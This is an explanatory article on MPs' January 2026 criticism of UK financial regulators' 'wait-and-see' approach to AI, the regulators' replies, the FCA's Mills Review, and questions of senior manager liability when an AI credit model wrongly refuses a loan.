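# MPs' criticism of UK financial regulators over AI, and how the Mills Review answered it

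## The committee, the regulators and the review

On 6 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers, published the Mills Review, a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The review is named after Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who led it. The trade magazine Computer Weekly wrote the same day, in *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, that the review "follows MPs' criticism of regulators".

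On 20 January 2026, the members of Parliament (MPs) on the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the January report. They judged that the FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI in finance, and that a "wait-and-see approach" was exposing the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm". Their complaints included unclear rules for firms, money advice from chatbots and the industry's reliance on a handful of technology companies. All three bodies rejected the criticism in April.

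### What the Treasury Committee can do

A select committee is a small group of MPs who examine the work of government. The Commons has one for each department, with up to eleven members who choose their own subjects, gather written and oral evidence and report to the House, according to the UK Parliament website. The Treasury Committee says it examines HM Treasury, the tax authority and associated public bodies, including the Bank of England and the FCA.

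The Committee can hold inquiries, publicise its findings and make recommendations to ministers or directly to a regulator. According to UK Parliament's glossary entry *Select committees*, a committee can also question officials and outside experts and require information from the government. It cannot change a rule, order the FCA to investigate a bank or bring a bill before the House. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that governments promise to answer every select committee report within 60 days and often take longer. The promise is only to reply, and ministers may reject every recommendation. The Committee published the replies to its January report after 86 days, although the Bank had written to the Committee about its response on 16 March, within the 60 days.

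Dame Meg Hillier, a Labour MP, chairs the Committee. Seven of its members are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat. Labour was in government when the Committee reported, so most of the MPs who criticised HM Treasury belonged to the same party as its ministers. That makes it hard to attribute the January report to opposition politics. The Institute for Government says chairs generally try to get every member to endorse a report, because a unanimous report does more to build support across the parties.

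### Who is responsible for what

The MPs directed one criticism at several institutions with different jobs, and much of the later argument was about which of them could act.

The FCA is responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition in UK finance. It authorises firms, writes rules for them and can punish those that break the rules. If a bank's AI system refuses loans unfairly or steers customers into unsuitable products, the FCA has to deal with it.

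The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, includes the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA looks at whether a firm has enough capital and could survive heavy losses or a computer failure. It would be concerned if a lender's AI model underestimated the chance of default across its whole mortgage book, even if the lender had treated every borrower fairly.

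The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also within the Bank, watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. It is concerned with what happens when many firms do the same thing at once. A hundred firms might each use a trading model that is sensible on its own, but the market could still fall sharply if all the models responded to bad news by selling. The FPC has no connection with the committees of MPs.

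HM Treasury is the government department in charge of financial policy and the law under which the regulators work. The FCA and the Bank make supervisory decisions independently of ministers, but the Treasury makes some decisions itself, including which companies come under the Critical Third Parties Regime. This regime provides powers to oversee outside suppliers, such as cloud computing companies, whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators can use those powers over a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it.

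### Existing rules, applied to AI

When the MPs reported, the UK had no financial rules written specifically for AI. The authorities relied on existing rules, which apply to a firm's conduct whatever technology it uses. Three of these rules recur throughout the dispute.

The Consumer Duty is an FCA rule that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It leaves the choice of tools to the firm, so a bank is responsible for a bad outcome whether a clerk or an AI model produced it.

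The Senior Managers Regime, part of the broader Senior Managers and Certification Regime, makes named individuals in a financial firm answerable for its conduct. It is meant to let the regulator identify who is responsible for each important area of the business, and so give that person a personal reason to prevent trouble.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. A bank that offers investment advice through its own chatbot is inside the perimeter. The maker of a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will usually be outside it, even when a user asks the tool where to invest a pension.

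Other rules that already bear on AI are more technical. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which appeared on the UK government's website eight days after the Mills Review, lists among them the PRA's 2023 guidance on managing the risks of models and the requirements on operational resilience, which means keeping services running through a disruption. The plan also records strong support among firms for this technology-neutral approach over a new regime for AI. The same firms asked for more practical explanation of how the general principles apply to particular AI systems. Both wishes can be met only if somebody writes that explanation, and this became one of the points at issue between the MPs and the FCA.

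### The inquiry

The Committee opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025, received 84 written submissions and held four hearings. In September it wrote to AI and cloud companies whose products the financial industry uses, and six answered. The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025), Parliament's dated record of the inquiry, lists the letters under 17 September and the answers under 9 October. The FCA did not supervise most of these companies, so the letters gave the MPs evidence from a part of the supply chain that the regulators did not oversee directly.

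The chair then wrote to the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the junior minister who handles financial services, on 20 October and received a reply on 29 October. The chair wrote again on 4 November and received a second reply on 13 November. HM Treasury therefore had two chances to put its position in writing before the MPs published their report in January.

### How many firms use AI

The MPs based their case for urgency partly on the finding that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. The figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey that the Bank and the FCA ran jointly and published on 21 November 2024. Another 10% of respondents planned to start using AI within three years. In the 2022 survey, 58% were using it.

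The three-quarters figure is a share of the 118 firms that responded, 87 of which were UK banks, international banks or insurers. Use varied by sector, from 95% of insurers to 57% of firms that run market infrastructure, such as exchanges and payment systems. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025, which grouped finance with real estate and found that only 21% of those firms had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. The plan also reports that large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. Three-quarters is therefore a reasonable estimate for the sort of institution that answers a Bank of England questionnaire, but probably much too high for the sector's small brokers and advisers.

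The Bank and the FCA defined AI broadly, and most of the uses that firms reported in 2024 were not chatbots. The most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, a statistical technique that combines many simple decision trees and predates the current wave of AI. Foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT, made up 17%. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. Half of the firms would have had nine uses or fewer, while the large international banks had a median of 49.

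The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series, has since replaced the 75% figure. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, reports the new share as 86% of 196 responding firms. The two regulators warned against a direct comparison with earlier years because both the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, so the apparent rise of eleven points may be partly due to which firms replied.

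The kind of AI that firms use has changed more strikingly than the headline figure. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. The 2024 survey counted foundation models, a slightly different category, at 17%, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. Firms had also begun to use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks within limits set by a person. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mainly to support decisions that people then took. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. DIGIT reports that 16% used agents to communicate with customers automatically, and that no more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive jobs such as making payments or executing trades. The technology that worried the MPs had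 spread quickly since they wrote, though firms still mostly kept it away from the most sensitive decisions.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board commissioned the review. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, dates the start of the work to late 2025, before the MPs reported. The review became public about a week after the MPs' January report, which helps to explain why the press linked the two. The FCA's project page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), dates the opening of the call for views to 26 January, and *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), a post on the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow, dates the announcement to 27 January.

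The call for views closed on 24 February, after a little over four weeks. Mills drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings and roundtables in the UK and abroad. The FCA also held its own focus groups and commissioned the research firm Yonder Consulting, which surveyed more than 5,000 holders of everyday bank accounts in April.

Mills had to consider retail financial services, the banking, insurance, borrowing, saving and investing that ordinary customers do. The Committee had looked at the whole financial sector, including shocks in markets where professional firms trade with one another. Mills also had to look further ahead, to 2030 and after, whereas the MPs were asking what the authorities should do in 2026. He writes that the pace of change surprised him, with developers releasing more than 20 frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the months between the start of his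 review and its publication.

Mills uses what he calls an autonomy spectrum, which classifies AI by how much is left for the human to do. In the first stage, the person operates the AI as a tool. In the second, the person and the AI plan and act together. In the third, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the person decides. In the fourth, the AI prepares an action that the person only has to approve. In the fifth, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person observes the results. Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach the fifth stage, but he argues that the regulator's concerns change as autonomy increases. In the early stages the concern is whether an answer is accurate, and in the later ones it is who consented to an action, who is accountable for it and who compensates the customer.

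The review is advice. Mills states that decisions on its recommendations rest with the FCA's Board and Executive, and he calls himself "an almost former regulator", so he would not be the one to carry them out. When the FCA published it, the regulator's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and said that the recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing. In that statement Alder did not commit the FCA to any of them. There are seven:

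1. Secure the regulatory perimeter and adapt it.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks.
4. Expand the AI Lab, the FCA's programme for firms that want to test AI.
5. Put the foundations of agentic finance in place, meaning finance in which AI agents act for people.
6. Build a supervisory model that uses AI, and adopt it within the FCA.
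7. Develop a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to improve people's financial capability.

### Timeline

- 21 November 2024: the Bank and the FCA publish the survey with the 75% figure.
- 3 February 2025: the Treasury Committee opens its inquiry.
- 17 September 2025: the Committee writes to AI and cloud companies, whose replies bear the date 9 October.
- Late 2025: Mills begins work for the FCA Board.
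- 20 January 2026: the Committee publishes the January report.
- 26 January 2026: the FCA opens the Mills Review's call for views.
- 16 April 2026: the Committee publishes the replies of HM Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, as the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026).
- 6 July 2026: the FCA publishes the Mills Review.
- 14 July 2026: the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* appears.
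- 26 October 2026: the Bank and the FCA publish the survey with the 86% figure.
- 4 November 2026: the Bank and the FCA write to the Committee's chair about the Critical Third Parties Regime and disruptions at Google Cloud.

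## The charge of waiting and seeing

The Treasury Committee's central conclusion, in paragraph 21 of its January report, was that the "three authorities are exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm" by taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in financial services. The nine members present agreed the report without a recorded vote.

In that sentence the MPs were warning of harm that might come. mallowstreet's trade press article *Mills Review seeks input on AI in financial services* reports that they also accepted that AI can benefit consumers, but thought the UK unprepared for AI-related shocks. Hillier repeated the warning in her own newspaper article. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* quotes her as writing that she did not feel confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI-related incident. She also called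 for a "more proactive approach" in remarks to the press, which appear in MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*. FCA officials had been calling their own approach proactive since at least October, so the two sides meant different things by the word.

A regulator can wait either by failing to look for a danger or by looking closely but not acting until the danger is evident. The authorities had little trouble showing that they were looking, and most of the argument has been about whether that was enough.

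### The hearing of October 2025

Hillier had put this accusation to the regulators as a question on 15 October 2025, three months before the MPs reported, when the Committee heard two witnesses from the FCA and two from the Bank. Both organisations describe their technology-neutral approach as technology-agnostic. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of the session, records Hillier asking how a regulator with that policy could show that it understood the extra risks of AI.

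Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, replied that a regulator could be agnostic without being blind. He said the FPC might add AI to its stress-test scenarios and could drop its neutral stance if something specific called for it. Hillier restated this as a promise to consider what to do once something dangerous had emerged. Hall agreed, and added that the big question was whether a risk was new or an old one developing.

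Hillier said that financial firms had told the Committee all was well, and that the regulators had told it they were monitoring. She asked the regulators, mainly the FCA, whether they knew what they were looking for or were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act". David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, answered that his supervisors were not coders and would not inspect individual models. He said they could look at what a firm had designed a product to do, what customers got from it and what controls the firm had placed around the technology.

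Parts of the supervisory method Geale described apply before a product goes wrong. But when Hillier asked about a stray piece of bad data inside a model, Geale said he did not think the FCA would spot it. Supervisors would notice when results drifted from what they or the firm expected, and would then expect the firm to fix the problem and find its cause. For that kind of failure, the charge of waiting and seeing was close to accurate.

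Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, defended the regulator more broadly, using the word "proactive" in at least five answers. Her main examples were two testing programmes that the FCA had opened that summer. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms synthetic data and Nvidia software to develop AI products, while AI Live Testing takes firms whose products are further along. Rusu said that watching firms build and test these systems helped the FCA see where the risks lay.

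She also gave a reason for holding back on new rules. Other jurisdictions had classed credit decisions as a high-risk use of AI, she said, but the FCA had since seen many cases in which AI gave borrowers better outcomes. If the FCA had written a rule early, it might now be rewriting it. City AM quotes Rusu as saying the existing regime had "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI".

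This is a respectable argument for delay, since a bad rule can do harm for years and a regulator that waits will know more when it writes one. The law firm HFW, analysing the January report, found the MPs' conclusion partly at odds with the thinking of other bodies and noted that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supports outcome-based approaches. But the argument covers only new rules. Someone could accept all of Rusu's reasoning and still support the three recommendations that HFW lists: guidance on the FCA's existing rules, AI-specific stress tests, and HM Treasury's use of its existing powers over major AI and cloud suppliers.

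Hall came nearest to describing wait-and-see as a policy. Hillier asked whether the FPC was likely to recommend new powers for the Bank to regulate AI. Hall replied that it was "too early" for recommendations because the systemic risks were still hypothetical. The committee was watching them, he said, and would respond if they grew. His answer is less damning given that the FPC's remit is threats to the whole system, and he saw none from the AI that firms had adopted by then. He expected firms and their supervisors to deal with smaller problems first.

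### What Mutton told the MPs

Paragraph 6 of the January report quotes a shortened version of an answer by Tom Mutton, the Bank's director of central bank digital currency, who spoke for it at the hearing. He was answering Hillier, who had just asked Geale about the stray piece of data and then invited the Bank to add something.

Mutton said the Bank cannot check every position in a bank's trading book, so it checks the framework around the book and the accountability of the managers. The Bank was working out how to apply the same approach to AI, partly through the AI Consortium, a forum it set up with the FCA. He thought it very difficult to put all the emphasis on preventing and detecting errors, and said supervision had to rest on frameworks, accountability and "dealing with the impact of situations when they occur".

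Mutton explained that last remark by comparison with operational resilience, where supervisors assume that disruptions will happen. They ask how a firm would respond and recover, and whether it would stay within its impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that it can allow. He wanted a balance between prevention, detection and remediation. He added that the Bank would not train everybody to take an AI model apart, but needed enough people who could question a firm's main choices of model and data.

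Quoting Mutton's remark about impact without the one about frameworks makes the Bank sound more reactive than the full answer does. There, Mutton presented recovery as a supplement to checks the Bank makes in advance, and raised it because Hillier had asked about an error that nobody catches. The shorter quotation does not reverse Mutton's meaning, since Mutton did tell the MPs that nobody could achieve zero errors and that the Bank would have to plan for failures. The full answer also helps the MPs' case, because Mutton said that how to extend the Bank's method to AI was still "the question", three years after the Bank and the FCA had published a discussion paper on the subject.

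### The replies in April

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied formally to Hillier in a letter dated 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the wait-and-see label near the start and again at the end, and used much of the space between to describe work the Bank had done or planned.

The first document on AI rules was the joint discussion paper of 2022, which explained how existing rules applied to AI and asked whether they needed to change. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to safe adoption. Respondents also suggested that live guidance or examples of best practice could help. The PRA issued guidance on model risk in 2023, and the Bank intends to build on it in 2026. The PRA also made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, so supervisors will raise it in their regular dealings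 with firms.

The FPC set out in April 2025 how AI could threaten the financial system. It chose four areas to watch:

- AI in the core financial decisions of banks and insurers
- AI in financial markets
- operational failures at AI suppliers
- changes in the cyber threat from outside

Later that year it warned that a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets could threaten financial stability, especially as developers borrowed more to build data centres and other infrastructure. The MPs' charge concerned the use of AI within finance, so this warning addressed a somewhat different worry.

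Much of the remaining work was consultation. The AI Consortium had groups studying reliance on a few model suppliers, new uses such as credit assessment and trading, the difficulty of explaining what generative AI does, and the spread of shocks between markets. The Bank held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and the PRA held two sessions with chief risk officers. Breeden also mentioned a taskforce of authorities and industry that had produced material for firms, including two severe cyber attack scenarios and an agreed split of security duties between AI suppliers and their financial customers. In response to the demand for stress tests, she described scenario analysis and simulations under way at the Bank.

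The FCA responded similarly. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA cited a year of extensive engagement with industry, the Supercharged Sandbox and a 2024 document explaining how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. The FCA also told the MPs that the Mills Review would add to its evidence. It held that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered firms' use of AI, according to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026).

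HM Treasury agreed with the MPs that AI brought significant opportunities and that its risks needed managing. Wiles reports that the Treasury wanted safe adoption, not adoption at any cost, and disputed that the overall framework was ineffective. It said it was gathering evidence on suppliers and expected to make its initial decisions about them in 2026.

Hillier responded differently to the three replies. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, quotes her as pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia". Her complaint about the Treasury concerned the unused powers over suppliers. The MPs had made the same charge against all three bodies in January, but by April Hillier, their chair, was pressing it hardest against the Treasury.

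### Whether monitoring is an answer

Breeden's list shows that the Bank had not ignored AI, but it is weaker evidence against the charge that the Bank was slow to act on what it learned. One way to test that charge is to check which items on the list required financial firms to do something differently.

The 2023 guidance on models told banks what supervisors expected of them, and it deliberately covered factors relevant to AI. It came out two years before the MPs opened their inquiry. The supervisory priorities for 2026 mean that firms must prepare for questions. The taskforce's scenarios can improve a firm's own tests if the firm uses them. The surveys, the roundtables and the Consortium mainly gave the Bank information. The Bank ran the roundtables partly to learn what was holding firms back from adopting AI, which might not have reassured the MPs.

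Respondents to the 2022 paper told regulators that practical guidance on AI could help firms, but in January 2026 the MPs were still asking the FCA to write some. This also supports the MPs' criticism, because the regulators had learned of a need through their monitoring and had not fully met it.

The FCA's testing programmes are closer to action, because staff work directly with firms before products reach the public, but they are small. Rusu told the MPs in October that more than 132 firms had applied to the Supercharged Sandbox and about 50 to AI Live Testing, and that the FCA had for years accepted about 30% of applicants to its innovation services. The FCA regulates around 50,000 firms. It planned to publish what it learned so that others could benefit, but firms can deploy AI without going through either programme.

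The Bank has a serious defence. On the day Breeden wrote her letter, the FPC published its view that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that created systemic risk. If that is right, heavy intervention would burden firms and customers while protecting them from very little. The FPC also asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, where a failure could spread. Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified".

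That promise depends on how quickly the Bank and the other authorities can act. The FPC thought that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the MPs on 14 July that the risks of financial instability had grown since January, and that the big new development was the news about frontier AI and its consequences for cyber risk (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Asked about the number of staff working on climate change, he said that the Bank had to allocate resources according to relative risk, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly". The Bank could redirect its own staff in response, but changing the law takes much longer.

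Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, made the point about law himself the following day, 15 July, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He told MPs that reform of consumer credit law began in 2018 or 2019 and could take eight to ten years by the time the FCA had written the rules that follow, whereas markets sometimes move within weeks. Because legislation would not necessarily keep up, he said, the FCA would have to make much more use of its existing powers over whole markets. He also said that the delay in bringing the regime for critical suppliers into force had created operational risk, and asked who owned that risk.

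Rathi's evidence supports the MPs' main worry, though it does not show that the FCA was at fault, because he was talking about a power that regulators had wanted ministers to use sooner. Watching and then acting is safe only when the authorities can act before the harm spreads, and Rathi, who led the FCA, thought that much of the system was too slow. "Wait and see" was a fair description of how the Bank and the FCA decided when to add to their rules, though it understated how hard they were working. It described the Treasury best, because the Treasury already had a power that the regulators wanted it to use.

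### Ministers wanted more AI, sooner

The MPs were pushing the regulators to act while the government was pushing them to help firms adopt AI. Hillier said at the October hearing that the prime minister had talked of moving fast to win a global race on AI, and that the FCA had a secondary objective to support growth. She asked whether the regulators felt pressure to take a light-touch approach.

None of the witnesses said that they did. Rusu described the FCA's approach as balanced, and agreed when Hillier said the FCA had written the same in a letter to the chancellor. Geale denied that the drive for growth was biasing the FCA's approach. He said that if AI could safely give more people financial advice, it would help both customers and the economy. Hall said that firms could adopt low-risk tools quickly but should take more time and do more testing with more important ones.

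The pressure continued on 28 January 2026, when the chancellor and two secretaries of state wrote to the Bank to encourage faster adoption, eight days after the Committee had accused the authorities of doing too little about risk. The Bank tried to satisfy both ministers and MPs. Breeden wrote to the MPs in April that it was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies", and that it wanted adoption to contribute to growth while the Bank safeguarded the integrity of the financial system. When Hillier asked for a more proactive approach, she meant protection against a major incident. The Bank used the word both for that and for encouraging firms to adopt AI.

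By July the FCA was more open about the conflict. In December 2025 it had written to the prime minister, asking the government to state more clearly how much risk it would tolerate in return for innovation and growth. Rathi told the MPs that ministers always encouraged the FCA to allow plenty of innovation, and that the FCA supported this. But he said it could not let new payment products in quickly and also guarantee that none would bring fraud or money laundering. He wanted ministers and Parliament to set thresholds, such as how much financial crime they would accept, and suggested that these could go in a letter setting out the regulator's remit.

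Bailey was less willing to accept a trade-off. When Hillier asked him in July whether the drive for deregulation and growth endangered financial stability, he replied that the country would not get growth without stability. He supported reviewing old rules but did not accept that regulators had to loosen bank capital rules to free up lending.

These answers make the MPs' charge look incomplete. The January report grouped the three authorities together, but one of them was part of the government that was urging the other two to help firms move faster. A regulator that delays a new AI rule may be waiting for evidence, as Rusu said, or it may be acting on what it thinks ministers want. The witnesses denied the second explanation, and nothing in their evidence disproves them. But Rathi's request for thresholds suggests that the FCA did not want to be the only one blamed if innovation went wrong.

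### Was the Mills Review an answer to the MPs?

The FCA launched the Mills Review a week after the January report. mallowstreet wrote that the call for input "comes after" the MPs' warning, and Computer Weekly reported the launch alongside their criticism, but neither said that the report prompted the review.

Mills started work in late 2025, so the January report cannot have prompted the review, though the inquiry behind it could have. The Committee had been taking evidence on AI since February 2025, and its October hearing, which included the question about waiting for something to go wrong, took place at about the time Mills began. An FCA board that knew MPs were examining its record on AI had a reason to commission a serious study. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and neither Mills's foreword nor his executive summary mentions the Committee.

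Rathi explained the review to the MPs on 15 July. He said the FCA was already doing a great deal about AI and wanted to ask questions about the future. He expected consumers to become more willing to let language models and agents handle core financial tasks, and said the FCA could not pretend that it would stop them. He did not present the review as a reply to the Committee, although he was speaking to its members.

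However, when the FCA replied in April to the January report, it did say that Mills's work would strengthen its evidence. The review had no findings at that point, so the FCA was answering a charge of waiting partly by promising a future report, which the MPs could reasonably have seen as further delay. The FCA therefore used the review to defend itself against the MPs' criticism, though that criticism probably did not prompt the review.

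Mills's conclusions give some support to each side. He judged the overall regulatory framework sound, and wrote that the pace of AI did not mean the FCA or anyone else should "rush to write rules". Rusu had told the MPs much the same. But Mills also wrote that the foundational work for safe adoption needed to accelerate, which was closer to Hillier's view, and that regulators would have to look beyond individual firms to risks that spread across the whole system.

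When Hillier questioned the FCA in July, she called the review "a useful piece of work" and asked what resources the FCA would need to keep up with such a fast-moving technology. Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's deputy chief executive, did not give a figure but said the regulator was training its senior leaders and already using AI in some supervisory and authorisation work.

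## Unclear rules and the liability of senior managers

One of the MPs' most practical complaints in January was that financial firms had to work out by themselves how existing rules apply to AI. They asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on two subjects:

- (a) how existing consumer protection rules apply to a firm's use of AI
- (b) who is accountable when AI causes harm, and how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers

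This was a modest request because it did not require changing the rules. The MPs wanted a more specific explanation than the FCA's 2024 one, so that a firm could apply it to a particular system. Eight days after the January report, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts similarly wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

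### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies to an online lender for £5,000 to replace her van. She earns enough to repay it and has never missed a payment. The lender bought its AI model from a software developer, and the model uses bank transaction data from another company. The model treats her irregular income as a sign of financial trouble and scores her below the lender's cut-off, so the lender's system refuses her within seconds.

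The Consumer Duty does not entitle her to the loan. Lenders can choose whom to lend to, and other FCA rules stop them lending to people who cannot afford the repayments. But the Duty requires the lender to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price, customer understanding and customer support. If the lender aims its loans at self-employed people, it should have checked before launch that the model could judge irregular incomes. It should also tell the plumber about the refusal in terms she can understand and give her a workable way to question it. Data protection law separately allows people to contest a significant decision made entirely by a machine and have a human review it.

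Whether the lender breached the Duty depends a lot on whether it has wrongly refused many applicants like the plumber. Every method of judging credit makes mistakes, and one mistaken refusal by an otherwise sound system would be hard to call a breach. The FCA would have a much stronger case if the model turns away self-employed people far more often than their finances justify and the lender has never checked for this. Geale told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that firms should test whether customers get the right outcomes and be able to show evidence of it.

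Wrongful refusals are hard to test in this way. A lender finds out which loans went bad, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model can therefore look accurate in the lender's accounts while turning away good customers. The lender could ask staff to re-examine a sample of refusals, or lend to a few applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay, although the second method may lose money.

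On 27 July 2026, the FCA published findings on how firms monitor customer outcomes. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm to customers. A small lender would still have to decide which indicators could reveal a wrongful refusal.

### Which manager answers for it

The FCA can also discipline a senior manager at the lender under the Financial Services and Markets Act. To do so, it must prove that the lender broke a regulatory requirement, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where that happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. Parliament dropped an earlier version of the law that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably.

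Senior managers must also follow conduct rules, one of which requires them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, where the Consumer Duty applies, these rules also require managers to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers".

It may be unclear which manager is responsible. Hillier suggested at the hearing that it would mainly be the chief executive and the chief risk officer, and Geale replied that it could also be the head of the business unit. Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look to the person in charge of operations, who usually runs the technology. Smaller lenders often have nobody in that formal role.

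In the plumber's case, the head of lending might have chosen the cut-off, the operations chief installed the model and the risk chief approved the tests. All three could have done their own part competently without anyone asking whether the model suited the self-employed. Firms must record what each senior manager is responsible for, so the lender could settle in advance who is responsible for the model, but only if someone realises that it involves all three managers.

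### Developer, data supplier and lender

The companies involved could also blame one another, and all of their claims could be true at once. The developer could say that it sold a general scoring model, and that the lender chose the cut-off and used the model on people unlike those in the training data. The data supplier could say that it passed on the plumber's transactions accurately and never claimed that irregular deposits meant distress. The lender could say that it bought a respected product, ran the tests the developer recommended and could not inspect the model because the developer treats its workings as a trade secret.

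The FCA would still hold the lender responsible as the authorised firm. The lender cannot transfer its regulatory duties to a supplier by contract, though it may be able to recover money from the supplier afterwards. Mills also writes that firms will still be responsible for the services they provide when they use third-party models or AI agents. The plumber would complain to the lender and, if that failed, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

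The law is fairly clear about which company answers to the regulator, but it is less clear what a manager there should do about a model that somebody else built and may change. Mutton said at the October hearing that managers' understanding was a particular concern where the models came from third parties. TheCityUK, an industry body for financial services, told the Mills Review that its members wanted clarity about specific uses of AI, especially those involving complicated supply chains and unregulated technology companies.

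### Can a manager control a model that nobody can explain?

Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology companies, argued most directly to the MPs that AI does not fit the Senior Managers Regime. Under the regime, managers are expected to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area. Innovate Finance argued that a manager cannot show control of a model if nobody can explain why it produces its results.

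John Grady, a member of the Committee, put a similar point to the regulators in October. He quoted Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, who has said that even the builders of these systems do not fully know what goes on inside them. Grady asked the witnesses for a quick yes or no, but Hall declined to give one. Hall accepted that nobody fully understands the models, but said that a firm needs an almost complete understanding for an important use and much less for a minor one. He said that an AI research assistant, for example, is much less risky than an AI trading agent.

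Hall's rule is sensible, but it does not settle the plumber's case. Hall sits on a committee concerned with the whole financial system, to which refusing one loan poses little risk. A £5,000 loan is important to the plumber, even though it is trivial to the lender, and the Consumer Duty requires the lender to consider the effect on the customer as well.

Geale took a harder line. Asked whether the FCA might create a new senior management role for AI, he replied that "I did not understand it" is "not a defence", and doubted that the regime needed a new role. He reasoned that a manager should understand what they are deploying, "or you should understand what you are seeking to achieve". These are different standards. The first would require the lender's manager to know how the model weighs irregular income, while the second would require them only to know whom the model should accept and to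 check that it did so. Geale spent most of the hearing defending the second standard, but firms that heard only his remark about defences might understandably fear that the first applied.

Geale also cited a precedent from the market for high-cost short-term credit, where the FCA had taken enforcement action against a firm that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing and whose customers got poor outcomes. He said that the Senior Managers Regime, the Consumer Duty, the rules on systems and controls and the basic conditions for authorisation gave the FCA the tools it needed. Grady replied that this was a case about algorithms and asked about AI. Geale was not aware of any case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management structures for AI were inadequate. The precedent suggests that the FCA can punish a lender for relying on an algorithm it does not adequately understand,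 but managers can learn little from it about what personal precautions would have been enough.

The wording of the law weakens Innovate Finance's argument, because the FCA has to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. The manager does not have to prove control of every output. For an opaque model, reasonable steps might include limiting what it can decide, testing it on different kinds of applicant and keeping a way to switch it off. But managers still have to guess which steps the FCA would accept, and the guess could affect their careers. This uncertainty is a good reason for the MPs' request about assurance, even if the regime and opaque models are not strictly incompatible.

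### How much explanation is possible

Firms can often explain part of what a model does. Rusu, who had worked on credit decisions before joining the FCA, said that a lender should record which variables best predicted the model's decision and check that the results matched what it expected of its customers. She would apply this to an AI model as to any other statistical model. In the plumber's case, the lender might find that the regularity of her deposits had affected the decision more than her total income had. The lender could then give her a reason, and could probably fix the problem.

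Mutton thought such techniques went "a good way" towards explaining a model but might not be enough, and that critical uses could need further safeguards, such as a kill switch. He thought it was especially hard to know when a model had changed, which matters to a manager who approved an earlier version. Mills adds that a model can become less reliable without anyone altering it, because products, fraud and customers' behaviour change. He also notes that models may answer similar questions differently, while a regulated firm may need to show why it treated two customers differently.

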